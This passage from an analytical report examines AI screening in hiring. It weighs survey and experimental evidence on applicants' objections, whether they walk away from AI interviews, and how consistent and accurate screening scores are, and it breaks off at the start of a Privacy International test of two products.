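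A CV tailored to get past the software may then annoy the person who reads it. Kathleen Walch of the Project Management Institute told Stoller (2026), in *Your résumé looks like a perfect match*, that she had received CVs "so overfit" to a vacancy that nobody could plausibly have all the skills they listed. She said such applicants probably won't get interviews. Cawley (2026) reported in *Neither side thinks hiring is working* that young applicants have started rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI.

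They have some reason to worry. Greenhouse surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026). Of the 500 in the UK and Ireland, 89% believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated. TechRadar's headline said 90% of recruiters "admit" it (Cawley, *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, 2026). But employers rarely learn whether someone they rejected was genuine, so the answers are largely guesses. The figure also doesn't show how often each respondent made the mistake. To the extent that recruiters made these judgements by eye, the answers suggest that human readers also reject people for bad reasons.

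### Whether employers feed their own flood

Critics can reply that employers helped create the problem they now cite as a reason for AI screening. An applicant who expects a machine to reject most applications has good reason to send more. Recruitment companies also solicit applications. The job site Indeed told Stoller that 70% of applications to sponsored jobs, which employers pay to promote, now come from its algorithm's recommendations. Many of those applicants might have found the job anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many applications the algorithm added.

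Employers also advertise jobs that they aren't actively trying to fill. These make up 18% to 22% of advertised jobs in a typical quarter, according to Greenhouse data cited by Axios. If a fifth of advertisements are for such jobs, applicants must send 25% more applications to reach the same number of real vacancies.

But Freelancer.com's experience suggests that applications can surge without AI screening. The site ranked applicants mostly by their reputation and past performance there, ignored what they wrote, and left the choice to employers. Applications per job still more than doubled. Easier writing and more people looking for work may be enough to cause such a rise. If only one employer gave up AI screening, it would probably still receive nearly as many applications, because applicants would keep the habits they had learned elsewhere.

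### Limits, fees and tests

One remedy is to limit how many applications a person can send. If Maya could apply for only ten jobs a month, her application to the building firm would again be some evidence of her interest. But she would waste one of the ten whenever she applied for a job that the employer didn't intend to fill.

Freelancer.com already combines a limit with a fee. At the time of Cui and colleagues' study, free members could make six applications a month, while members could pay $4.99 for 50 or $8.95 for 100. Jobs in the study still attracted an average of 51 applications. There may have been even more without the limits, but a site that sells extra applications has little reason to restrict them, and a price of about nine cents each deters few people. A higher fee would deter more people, but it would be hardest on the unemployed. At £1 per application, someone who needed 91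 applications for a good chance of an interview would pay £91.

Skills tests address the loss of information more directly, because applicants produce the evidence under conditions the employer sets. Criteria, a company that sells such tests, surveyed 998 hiring leaders with the research firm Lighthouse. Only 2% named the CV as the evidence they trusted most, yet two-thirds still began by screening CVs, according to State of AI. Candidates who take a timed test at home can probably outsource it to an AI agent on the same computer, though the State of AI page, which relies heavily on Criteria, argues that they can't.

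Testing everyone also moves the work from employer to applicant. A half-hour test for all 400 of the building firm's applicants would take 200 hours of their time to save a recruiter 20 hours of reading. Testing only a shortlist would be easier to justify, but the firm would then need some way to choose it.

Chait proposes offering every applicant an interview with a voice AI, which Greenhouse sells. This would let Maya explain her experience in her own words, but she would still have to go through software to reach the recruiter. Employers have more often turned to people. Kitson reports that 49% of employers in the UK and Ireland who had changed their hiring because of fake or AI-generated applications had added another human interview. These extra interviews go to applicants who have already passed the screening.

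## What applicants object to: wrong rejections or the absence of a person

If software rejects an applicant before any interview, she might object that the decision was wrong because she could have done the job. She might also object that a person should have read her application, even if that person would have rejected her too. The first objection is about the result and the second is about the procedure, so an employer can address one without addressing the other.

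A thought experiment helps separate the two objections. Suppose 20 of the building firm's 400 applicants could do the job well, and the firm has 20 interview places. A recruiter who reads every application gives 16 places to able applicants and wrongly rejects the other four. Suppose software then replaces the recruiter and also wrongly rejects four. If Maya is one of them, she has lost an interview she deserved. But she can't argue that bringing back the recruiter would reduce mistakes, because the recruiter would also have wrongly rejected four people, though perhaps different ones. She might still object to who was wrongly rejected, for instance if all four were women. That objection is also about results, but it isn't answered by showing that the recruiter and the software make the same number of mistakes.

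Suppose the firm then improves the software until it wrongly rejects only two people. Anyone who cares only about the number of mistakes should now prefer the software to the recruiter. Maya may still resent that nobody considered her six years of payroll work and that nobody will listen if she disputes the decision.

Requests for explanations and appeals are harder to classify because both have practical uses. Maya might learn from an explanation to name her payroll software next time, and she might win the interview on appeal. If the screening software never made a mistake, an appeal could not correct anything, so an applicant who still wanted one would be objecting to the procedure.

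### An experiment on 1,919 job seekers

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tried to measure the two objections separately. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The descriptions varied in six ways:

- who decides: AI alone, a human choosing among applicants who pass an AI screen, or a human who receives the AI's suggestions
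- the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects: 10%, 20% or 30%
- whether applicants get a meaningful explanation
- whether they can ask for a human evaluation from the start
- whether a human will look again after a rejection
- whether an independent auditor checks the system for bias

Researchers call this a conjoint design. In one pair, the first system let AI decide alone and wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants. The second had a human decide and gave an explanation, but wrongly rejected 30%. A single choice between them can't show which feature led the respondent to choose it. But the researchers drew every feature at random, so across all 30,704 descriptions, systems with and without a second look were otherwise alike on average. Respondents chose 57.9% of the systems that offered a second look and 42.3% of those that didn't. The gap of 15.6 percentage points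 is therefore the effect of the second look.

| Change to the system | Chosen before the change | Chosen after | Estimated effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone → AI suggests, human decides | 32.0% | 60.4% | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 35.7% | 64.2% | 28.5 |
| AI alone → AI screens first, human decides | 32.0% | 57.5% | 25.7 |
| Human looks again after a rejection | 42.3% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
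| Human evaluation available from the start | 43.5% | 56.5% | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 43.7% | 56.4% | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 46.6% | 53.5% | 6.8 |

(The researchers estimated the effects together, so some differ slightly from the gap between the two percentages.)

Human involvement, averaged over its two forms, was worth 27.2 points to job seekers, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The error rate varied independently of who decided, so their preference for a human was separate from their strong preference for a lower stated error rate.

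An average effect combines how many people prefer a feature with how strongly they prefer it, so it doesn't show that a typical applicant would accept 20 more wrongful rejections per hundred qualified people in exchange for a human decision. Still, the preference for a human was widespread. Among respondents who saw both kinds of system, 77% chose those with a human at a higher rate than those without, although eight choices give only a rough measure of any one person's preference. The preference was about as strong among the three-quarters of respondents who said AI had evaluated them before as among the rest, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain it.

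### Whether people want an appeal only to correct mistakes

Wang and colleagues then tested why applicants value these features. If people want a second look only because it can reverse mistakes, they should want it more when mistakes are common. With 100 qualified applicants, a second look could correct at most 10 wrong rejections at the lowest error rate and 30 at the highest. Its effect on choices rose by only 0.1 points between those rates. The effects of the option of a human from the start, the explanation and the audit rose by about one point or less. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any change within five points as negligible, and all four features met that criterion.

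The effect of human involvement was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop at 30% depends on the statistical model, so it is weak evidence that people lose faith in human involvement as errors increase. The effect showed no sign of growing with the error rate, although growth would be expected if people cared only about mistakes.

Wang and colleagues read these results as consistent with applicants valuing procedure partly for its own sake. They also suggest that respondents may have doubted a second look would work in a system that made so many mistakes, or taken the offer of one as a sign that the system made fewer mistakes than stated. A simpler possibility is that respondents gave each attractive feature a fixed number of points and added them up, which would produce the same flat pattern even if they liked appeals only as a way to reverse mistakes. Few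 people making eight quick choices are likely to multiply an error rate by the chance of a successful appeal.

Respondents preferred a human who receives AI suggestions to a human who sees only the applicants who pass an AI screen, but by just three points, and the margin didn't grow when the AI made more mistakes. The difference matters a great deal for Maya, because in the second system nobody reads her application if the software rejects her. Either job seekers are reassured by a human anywhere in the process, or many respondents didn't think through that consequence.

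The choices were also hypothetical. Respondents couldn't refuse both systems, and appeals took no time or effort. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and don't represent all job seekers. In separate questions, they rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 out of 5 on average, and an employer's right to decide this way at 2.85. Disapproval of a procedure may therefore be a poor guide to whether someone will tolerate it.

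A smaller experiment suggests that people may mind less who decides when they have no other decision-maker to compare. Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler had nearly 250 people complete an online job application exercise, then told them that an algorithm, a hiring manager or a manager using an algorithm had accepted or rejected them. Ratings of fairness didn't seem to vary with the decision-maker, according to the University of Kansas's *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*. It helped to give applicants a reason, such as a qualification that they lacked and others had.

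The experiment had so few people in each group that it could have missed a moderate effect. The format may matter too, because Wang and colleagues presented "AI decides alone" beside a human alternative, which invites people to notice that no person is involved. Real applicants receive one decision, often without knowing who or what made it.

### What psychologists already knew about fair selection

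Applicants wanted fair procedures before AI screening existed. In 1993 the psychologist Stephen Gilliland set out criteria by which applicants judge how employers select people. They include the method's relevance to the job, a chance to show what one can do, consistent treatment of all applicants, an explanation, and respectful treatment. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of the avatars that conduct AI interviews, draws on the same tradition of studying how people judge both outcomes and procedures.

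Complaints about AI fit these criteria well. On job relevance, *Job seekers crave transparency for ADM in recruitment* (Moss, 2025; ADM is automated decision-making) quotes a graduate who was asked by an employer to pump up virtual balloons without bursting them. The graduate wondered whether the game was "a measurement of skill". This was a test rather than a screening of CVs, but a payroll clerk whose score depends on construction experience could ask the same question.

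The chance to perform comes up often in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), a Pew Research Center survey of American adults. A bartender doubted that AI would recognize her social skills. Of those surveyed, 44% thought AI would be worse than humans at seeing potential in applicants who don't perfectly fit the job description, and 17% thought it would be better.

Pew found that 47% of respondents expected AI to do better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, while 15% expected it to do worse. People can accept the employers' argument about a uniform standard and still dislike AI screening, because consistency is only one of the things they want.

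On explanation, Moss reports that none of the 33 job seekers in the ICO's focus groups could recall an employer telling them about automated decision-making when they applied. They guessed it was being used from the speed of a rejection or from identical emails. A man in his 40s expressed the complaint about respect most plainly when he told Pew that to AI he was "just a series of keywords".

Job relevance and a chance to perform affect results as well as procedure, since an employer that tests the wrong thing will probably hire the wrong people. Respect need not affect results. According to Wang and colleagues, Lind, Kanfer and Earley found in 1990 that giving people a say made a decision seem fairer even when they spoke too late to change it. An employer could gain some goodwill by inviting comments that nobody will act on, which is a reason not to treat applicants' satisfaction as proof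 that a procedure is fair.

Pew also asked the 66% of adults who wouldn't want to apply to an employer that uses AI in hiring decisions to give their main reason. The largest group, 44% of them, said AI would miss the human side of applicants or that they preferred the human touch. Another 10% mentioned flawed design, and 3% specifically mentioned design flaws that could lead to bias or discrimination. The 44% category combines objections to procedure with objections to results, because someone who says AI can't recognise patience or kindness is predicting that it will make bad choices.

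### How the question changes the answer

Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,004 adults in mid-December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and 61% of them had heard nothing about AI in hiring. The survey is now mainly useful as history, but it still shows clearly how much the stage of hiring matters, because the same people answered questions about reviewing applications and about the final decision.

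ThriveMap, which sells pre-hire assessments to employers, ran a more recent British survey. The Global Recruiter's *Less than one in four people think AI to screen and select* (2026) reports that 49% called using AI to screen and select candidates unfair and 22% called it fair. Asked who should make recruitment decisions, 41% wanted only humans to screen and select candidates, 32% would let AI support humans, and 14% would be happy for AI to decide.

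The table's last column excludes respondents who took neither side, because some surveys make it easier than others to avoid choosing.

| Survey | Question | Against | In favour | Against, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, US, 2022 | AI reviewing job applications | 41% | 28% | 59% |
| Pew, US, 2022 | AI making the final hiring decision | 71% | 7% | 91% |
| Pew, US, 2022 | Applying to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions | 66% | 32% | 67% |
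| ThriveMap, UK, 2026 | AI screening and selecting candidates | 49% | 22% | 69% |
| ThriveMap, UK, 2026 | Any role for AI in recruitment decisions | 41% | 46% | 47% |

On the same basis, YouGov's 64% becomes 71%, close to ThriveMap's 69%. Yet fewer than half of ThriveMap's respondents who took a side wanted to exclude AI altogether, so some people evidently think AI screening is unfair but would accept it in a supporting role. The apparent gap between generations also depends on the question's wording. Among people aged 55 and over, 66% called AI screening and selection unfair, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. But the two groups were almost equally likely to want humans alone to decide (45% and 44%).

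Comparisons between surveys are less reliable. The recruitment site Totaljobs found that 62% of 2,002 UK workers felt uncomfortable applying where AI runs the entire process, according to Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room*. A slightly larger share told YouGov that it was unacceptable for AI even to help narrow down applicants. These figures don't show that people mind total automation less, because the surveys questioned different people and feeling uncomfortable isn't the same as finding something unacceptable.

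The ICO's focus groups had more time to think than Pew's respondents, but their answers follow the same pattern. Revealing Reality's *ADM in Recruitment Summary Report* (2025) describes discussions of about two hours with people who had applied for a job in the previous three months. Moss reports that the participants were comfortable with automated filtering, but all of them were strongly negative about fully automated decisions.

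Other surveys separate objections to results from objections to procedure less clearly. In CV-Library's survey, 46% of candidates named unfair rejection as one of their biggest frustrations, according to Workplace Journal's *Majority of jobseekers believe AI is unfairly filtering out candidates*. "Unfair" could mean that the employer turned down a good applicant or that nobody read the application.

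In King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 52% of the 2,000 people surveyed in the UK and 60% of the employers surveyed expected AI to make corporate decisions less transparent and accountable. The survey had no questions about screening, but 48% of the public said they would rather avoid technologies based on AI, so some opposition to AI screening may be a dislike of AI in general.

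### How carefully people imagine recruiters read

Defenders of AI screening can reply that the public compares software with a kind of recruiter who is rare in practice. Wang and colleagues never told respondents how accurate a human evaluation would be if they asked for one from the start. Those respondents, like YouGov's, may therefore have pictured someone more careful than an overloaded recruiter.

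People seem to judge AI more kindly when they have a realistic alternative in mind. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research in which employees considered AI performance evaluations fairer and more accurate than the average human manager's. But it also cites a study in which applicants tended to see AI screening of CVs as less fair than human decisions. Employees know what their managers are like, whereas applicants rarely see a recruiter work. One woman who had helped with a company's hiring told Pew that sorting through thousands of applications was tedious and that using AI sounded like "a good advancement".

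The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* goes further, citing "important evidence" that people see automated processes as potentially fairer than human ones. Some of that evidence comes from research the ICO commissioned, in which focus groups were hostile to full automation. This suggests that people can see automation as potentially fairer and still want a human to decide.

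This reply is strongest against the complaint about results. If applicants overestimate how well recruiters read applications, they also overestimate how many mistakes a return to human screening would prevent. The reply also weakens part of the complaint about procedure, since a recruiter who never opens Maya's CV hasn't listened to her either. She wants someone's attention, and having a recruiter in the process doesn't guarantee that she gets it.

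But better information might not change many minds. In Piercy and Baumler's experiment, telling applicants that a hiring manager had made 1,000 unbiased decisions made the outcome seem fairer, but making the same claim about an algorithm made it seem less fair than saying nothing. Applicants may also disbelieve an employer who publishes a low error rate for its software. A direct test would be to tell applicants how often the software and a recruiter each wrongly reject people, and how long the recruiter spends on each CV, then let them choose between the two.

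## Whether applicants walk away

Someone who finds AI screening unacceptable can refuse it, which here means not applying for a job, or leaving a hiring process, because the employer uses AI. Suppose the building firm's advertisement says that software will score every application, and Maya closes the page for that reason. She has refused, but the firm can't tell her apart from someone who closed the page because the commute is too long.

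People abandon applications for many ordinary reasons, such as running out of time, losing interest or accepting another offer. A high drop-out rate is therefore weak evidence that applicants are refusing AI screening, unless it is compared with the rate among similar applicants who faced no AI. This applies to the 75% non-completion rate that Aka and Palikot found for an AI interview.

Applicants also have to know about the software before they can refuse it, and employers seldom tell them. This may be why most of the evidence is about AI interviews, which are harder to miss than CV screening.

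### What job seekers report

The most quoted figures come from Greenhouse, which sells an AI interviewer. In its *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), 38% of 1,200 American job seekers said they had left a hiring process because it included an AI interview. The UK figure was 30%, according to HR Grapevine's *'Making a bad system worse'* (2026). Germany had the highest rate of the five countries surveyed, at 42%, according to Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* (2026).

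In two later surveys that asked people what they would do, far fewer said they would leave the hiring process. *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (Human Resources Director, 2026) covers Greenhouse's October survey, and *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (The Global Recruiter, 2026) covers one by the careers firm Careerminds UK.

| Survey | Respondents | Answer | Share |
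|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse, May | 1,200 US job seekers | Have left over an AI interview | 38% |
| Greenhouse, May | The same | Haven't, but would | 12% |
| Greenhouse, May | UK job seekers | Have left over an AI interview | 30% |
| Greenhouse, May | The same | Haven't, but would | 19% |
| Greenhouse, October | 2,832 job seekers in five countries | Would withdraw if no human conversation were available at first | 10% |
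| Careerminds, November | 1,000 UK full-time workers | Would definitely or probably withdraw if the first interview were with AI | 11.2% |

These results conflict less than they appear to. The May survey asked whether people had ever left, and an active job seeker may face many AI interviews. If each person had a 5% chance of refusing any given interview, independently of the others, about 37% would refuse at least one of nine. The October survey also offered alternatives to leaving, and 36% chose a written application while 27% chose an AI interview.

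Greenhouse concludes that candidates "aren't rejecting AI" but the way employers use it. That conclusion suits a company selling what it presents as a better version of AI hiring, though some of its data fit that conclusion. Only 19% of the American respondents wanted less AI in hiring. The most common trigger for leaving was a pre-recorded video interview scored by AI with no human present (33%), followed by an employer's failure to disclose how it would use AI (27%). The 33% may include people who disliked recording themselves, being scored by software or having nobody to talk to. Greenhouse's chief people officer, Sharawn Tipton, told Burleigh (2026), in *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round*, that candidates were reacting to "a feeling of being processed rather than considered".

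None of these surveys measures how many people refuse to have their CVs screened by AI. They also rely on people's own accounts of why they dropped out, and someone who was already losing interest may prefer to blame the AI.

### Telling job seekers about the algorithm

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who learns about the AI. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes one with 4,562 job seekers. Participation was about a quarter lower among people told that AI had matched them to a job than among those told that a human had, or told nothing about the source.

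An earlier draft describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 4,534 participants. Bana and Boudreau (2023), in *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, emailed students at an American university about eight short-term paid jobs. The candidates were students whose LinkedIn profiles contained keywords the employers had chosen, so the researchers could truthfully tell some students that the employer had generated the list of candidates and others that an AI matching algorithm had. They recorded who clicked the link to the job.

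About 8.2% of students clicked. Mentioning AI lowered the rate by 2.3 percentage points, while mentioning the employer changed it by only 0.1 points. The software did a keyword search, which many people wouldn't call AI, so the students were reacting to the label.

The students may have been put off by the competition they expected rather than by the algorithm itself. A student who thinks an algorithm has invited thousands of people may decide that the job isn't worth pursuing. Bana and Boudreau found that students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics accounted for most of the drop, which they read as a sign of aversion among people less familiar with algorithms. But the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. The later paper puts more weight on expectations about competition and the quality of the match, and finds these patterns strongest among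 people with technical backgrounds. The experiment shows that disclosure can put people off, but not how much of the effect is due to objection to the algorithm.

The study also tested a stage before screening. The students learned how someone had found them but not how anyone would judge their applications, and clicking is a much smaller commitment than applying.

### When an LLM judges the application

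*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) studied a setting closer to AI screening. Its 1,191 participants, all UK residents, did a timed adding task and then wrote a short application describing their motivation, strategy and performance. Each participant was in a group of four. Applicants won £16 if their application ranked first and nothing otherwise, while those who didn't apply received £4. Applying therefore paid more on average only for someone with a better than one-in-four chance of winning.

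Participants decided whether to apply under each of four ways of scoring the applications. The LLM was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Who gives the final score | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| A human who has seen the LLM's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| The LLM, after seeing a human's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| The LLM alone | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Replacing the human screener with the LLM cut applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. About one in seven women and one in ten men who would have applied under human screening did not apply. When a human still made the final decision, the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

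The paper emphasises the stronger effect on women, but the evidence for a difference between the sexes is thin. The two drops differ by only 1.4 points, which chance could easily produce in a sample of this size. The researchers split participants by whether they had chosen to compete for pay in the adding task. Among those who had avoided competition, applications fell by about the same amount for men (4.5 points) and women (4.2). The extra drop among women came from those who had chosen to compete, whose application rate fell from 55.4% to 50.0%, which wasn't a statistically significant fall either.

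More worryingly, the LLM rated applications from women who avoided competition highest of any group, yet only 19% of these women applied when it decided alone. They underestimated how well they would do. If this happened in real hiring, employers would lose applicants whom their software would have rated highly.

These effects are much smaller than opinion surveys might suggest. In Pew's 2022 survey, 66% of Americans said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI in hiring decisions. In the experiment, where £16 was at stake, most people who would have applied to a human also applied to an LLM. But £16 is far less than a salary, and the experiment can't show what someone who needed a job to pay rent would do.

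### Why AI can attract women in one setting and deter them in another

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports an earlier field experiment using a real web design job advertised between November 2021 and February 2022. The researchers told some applicants that AI software would evaluate them and others that a hiring team would. When told AI would evaluate them, women were more likely to complete the application and men less likely. The gender gap in completion narrowed by 36%, with no loss in the number or quality of completed applications.

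Men responded negatively to AI in both experiments, so only the results for women conflict. A likely explanation is that applicants compare the software with the human evaluator they would expect to face instead. Surveys by Avery and colleagues suggest that women were more willing to complete an application for AI partly because they expected human evaluators to be biased against them. Suppose a woman thinks an AI evaluator would lower her chance of an interview by three percentage points because it misses her strengths, and a recruiter's prejudice would lower it by five. She would expect to do better with the AI, unless she had reason to think the recruiter was not prejudiced.

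The adding task gave women less reason to fear prejudice. Irlenbusch and colleagues hid applicants' gender from the evaluator in half the cases. If women had feared a biased evaluator, more of them should have applied when their gender was hidden, but hiding it made no detectable difference to how many applied.

Other differences between the studies may matter too. The web design applicants had already shown interest in a real job and learned about only one kind of evaluator, while the other participants could compare four. The earlier experiment also ended before ChatGPT's release, when people may have had a quite different idea of AI evaluation. The technology sector alone is a less convincing explanation, because women in other industries said in a separate survey that AI would affect their willingness to apply in much the same way.

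The same three economists, working with Edwin Ip, later showed in *A Brave New World of Hiring* how much the format of an interview can matter. They randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for American technology jobs to record answers on a website, attend a live online interview or continue without an interview. The last group shows how many applicants drop out for reasons unrelated to the interview.

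Recorded interviews reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, or 53%. Live interviews reduced it by 17 points, or 20%. These figures imply that about 85% continued with no interview, 68% with a live one and 40% with a recorded one. The live group had only 94 people, so its figure is less certain. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

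About half of the people asked to record themselves were in groups whose answers humans would assess, so AI scoring alone can't explain the 53% drop. In a follow-up experiment with more than 600 people interested in the jobs, participants thought that recorded interviews were less fair and that employers invited more candidates to them. Some people who say they left because of AI may have left mainly because they disliked talking to a camera with nobody there.

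### Seventy thousand applicants in the Philippines

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against widespread refusal. Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires for other firms, and studied 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed an initial screening were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent disclosed at the start that it was an AI. In every group, applicants also took a test of language and analytical skills, and they knew that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the hiring decision.

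When given the choice, 78% of applicants chose the AI interviewer. Of those assigned to it, 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to one. Another 7% of interviews had technical problems. Applicants accepted job offers at similar rates after human and AI interviews, and were about equally willing to recommend the company to a friend. They found the AI less natural to talk to, but fewer reported gender discrimination after an AI interview (3.3%) than after a human one (6.0%).

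The employer's results improved as well. Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants interviewed by AI and 8.70% of those interviewed by humans. Among all applicants, those interviewed by AI were 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Most of that difference came from the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, both increases were 6%.

The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. It didn't, and transcripts suggest that this was partly because AI interviews covered more of the required topics on average and drew out more of the information recruiters used in their decisions. The recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants interviewed by AI but relied more on the language test when deciding whom to hire.

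This is a large randomised experiment with real jobs, so it is much stronger evidence than surveys of what people say they would do. After the experiment ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG as chief AI economist. That is a good reason for other teams to repeat the work, but it isn't enough to dismiss the result.

The finding may not extend to other kinds of work. Customer service employers look for clear speech and patience, which a short structured conversation can reveal fairly well. An experienced payroll manager or a surgeon might expect an interviewer who understands the work, and might have other offers. Applicants in the study were also generally positive about AI. A month is a short time to judge whether someone was a good hire, although it matters a lot to employers who lose new staff quickly.

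The AI's limited role matters even more, because it only asked the questions and a person made the decision. Human involvement was among the features job seekers valued most in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and the Philippine applicants had it whichever interviewer they faced. They also got a conversation, which AI screening of a CV doesn't provide. The 78% figure is good evidence that many people will talk to a machine when a human judges the result, but it doesn't show that they would accept being rejected by a machine.

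### Whether refusal costs employers anything

In theory, if good applicants avoid firms that use AI, those firms will make worse hires and have a reason to stop using it. Tipton warns that people who walk away also damage an employer's reputation by telling friends or posting on social media. But Greenhouse's figures don't show a clear loss of reputation. After an AI interview, 38% of American candidates thought better of the employer and 34% thought worse.

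An employer with too many applications may welcome losing some. If the building firm lost a quarter of its 400 applicants by disclosing its software, it would still have 300 for one job, and reading all their applications properly would take 15 hours instead of 20. At the 11.2% withdrawal rate in the Careerminds survey, it would lose about 45. Losing a quarter would hurt the firm more if it had advertised for a specialist and received only four applications.

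The employer's loss also depends on which applicants leave. Recorded interviews put off the most qualified technology applicants in Avery and colleagues' experiment. In the Philippines, applicants who chose a human interviewer had higher test scores than those who chose the AI. Bana and Boudreau found that the AI label was just as likely to put off students in the fields employers wanted most as it was to put off other students. So some employers probably lose people they would have liked to hire.

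Employers will find it hard to notice applicants walking away. Someone who never applies leaves no record, and someone who stops halfway looks the same as an applicant who found another job. To measure the loss, an employer would have to randomly vary what it tells applicants, as these researchers did, and few have much reason to do this when plenty of applications still arrive. Experience isn't a reliable substitute, since PSG's recruiters misjudged how its AI interviews would turn out.

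Refusal is also easier for people with secure jobs, who lose little by skipping an advertisement. *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews* (Cawley, 2026) focuses on employed people. Yet everyone in the Careerminds survey worked full-time, and only 5.5% said they would definitely withdraw. A third would go ahead but feel uncomfortable, and about a quarter said it would depend on the role or the salary. Unemployed people have more to lose by refusing. In Greenhouse's May survey, 28% of Americans who completed an AI interview reached the next round, and someone short of money may be unwilling to give up that chance.

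Applicants who object could ask for a human interviewer instead of withdrawing, and 46% of Greenhouse's American respondents wanted that option. But employers can draw conclusions about applicants from that request. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a study by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi that used the Philippine experiment to model what happens when applicants can choose their interviewer. If employers ignored the choice, applicants gained and employers lost. If employers treated it as information about ability, stronger applicants gained and weaker ones ended up worse off than if they had been assigned an interviewer at random. This held even when applicants knew how employers would use their choice. A right to choose would protect weaker applicants better if recruiters couldn't see what each person had chosen.

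The more employers use AI screening, the more an applicant who refuses it reduces her chance of an interview. Suppose Maya has found 45 suitable vacancies and has a 5% chance of an interview at each, which gives her a 90% chance of at least one. If 58% of those employers use AI screening, the share in Resume Genius's June survey, and she refuses them all, 19 vacancies remain and her chance falls to about 62%. If 90% use it, four or five vacancies remain and her chance falls to about 20%.

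The remaining employers could advertise that a person reads every application. That might win them good applicants, especially in trades with a shortage of workers. But they would also attract people who had refused to apply elsewhere, and their recruiters would have more applications to read.

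## Wrong rejections: how consistent and accurate the scores are

When Maya says she could have done the job well enough to be hired, she is claiming that she was wrongly rejected. How often software wrongly rejects people depends on whether its scores are reliable, meaning that the same application gets the same score each time, and valid, meaning that higher scores go to people who would do the job better.

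A score can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the building firm's software gave one point for every ten words in a CV. Maya would get the same score however often she applied with the same CV, but the score would have nothing to do with her skill at payroll. Rerunning the software would never expose the problem. A score that varies a lot between runs can't be very valid, because some of the differences between applicants are noise. If Maya's score averages 0.71 but typically varies by 0.05 from one run to the next, she will fall below the threshold of 0.70 about 42% of the time.

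Anyone can check reliability by submitting the same CV twice and comparing the scores. Validity is much harder to check because it requires knowing how well applicants would have done the job, including those the employer turned down. Researchers mostly use measures that are easier to observe, such as whether a candidate passes an interview or which of two invented CVs lists more qualifications.

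### Ten good applicants whom nobody misses

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them are suitable. The software passes 80% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the others.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded to the recruiter | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Rejected | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The software passes 135 applications to the recruiter, and 40 of them, or 30%, come from suitable people. A random selection of 135 would include about seven suitable people, so the software is useful. But it also wrongly rejects ten of the 50 suitable applicants, or one in five. Only about 1% of the 865 rejected applicants are suitable, so most of those who believe the software wrongly rejected them are mistaken.

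The employer rarely finds out about the ten suitable people the software rejected. It fills the vacancy from the 40 suitable people who got through, the new employee does well, and nobody learns how the others would have done. The firm could have someone read a random 100 of the rejected applications, but on average these would include only one suitable person, and there is a 29% chance they would include none. The 95 unsuitable people who got through are much easier to notice, because the recruiter has to read their applications. An employer who adjusts the software in response to the mistakes it notices will therefore tend to make it stricter, so that it rejects more suitable people.

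With a more lenient threshold, 90% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the others might pass. That would cut wrongful rejections from ten to five, but the recruiter would have 235 applications to read instead of 135. Reading the extra 100 at three minutes each would take five hours, or one hour for each suitable applicant no longer rejected.

These rates are invented. Outsiders can't easily measure the real ones, but they can test whether a product gives one CV a steady score.

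### One CV, ten scores

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published on 9 July 2026, reports the campaign group's January and February tests of two products, Manatal and Talenteria. Manatal is an applicant tracking system that can also add public social media data to an applicant's profile. Talenteria automates parts of recruitment, including CV screening, and uses OpenAI's models for at least some of this.

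The group reposted its own old advertisements for a legal officer and a technologist, each ten times on both products. Two staff members wrote short, truthful CVs, one for each job, and applied to all ten listings with the same CV. They then repeated this with CVs written by ChatGPT. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex*, they told ChatGPT their names and previous jobs, pasted in the advertisement and asked for a CV "using the information from this posting".

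| Product and job | Scores for the person's own CV | Scores for the ChatGPT CV |
|---|---|---|
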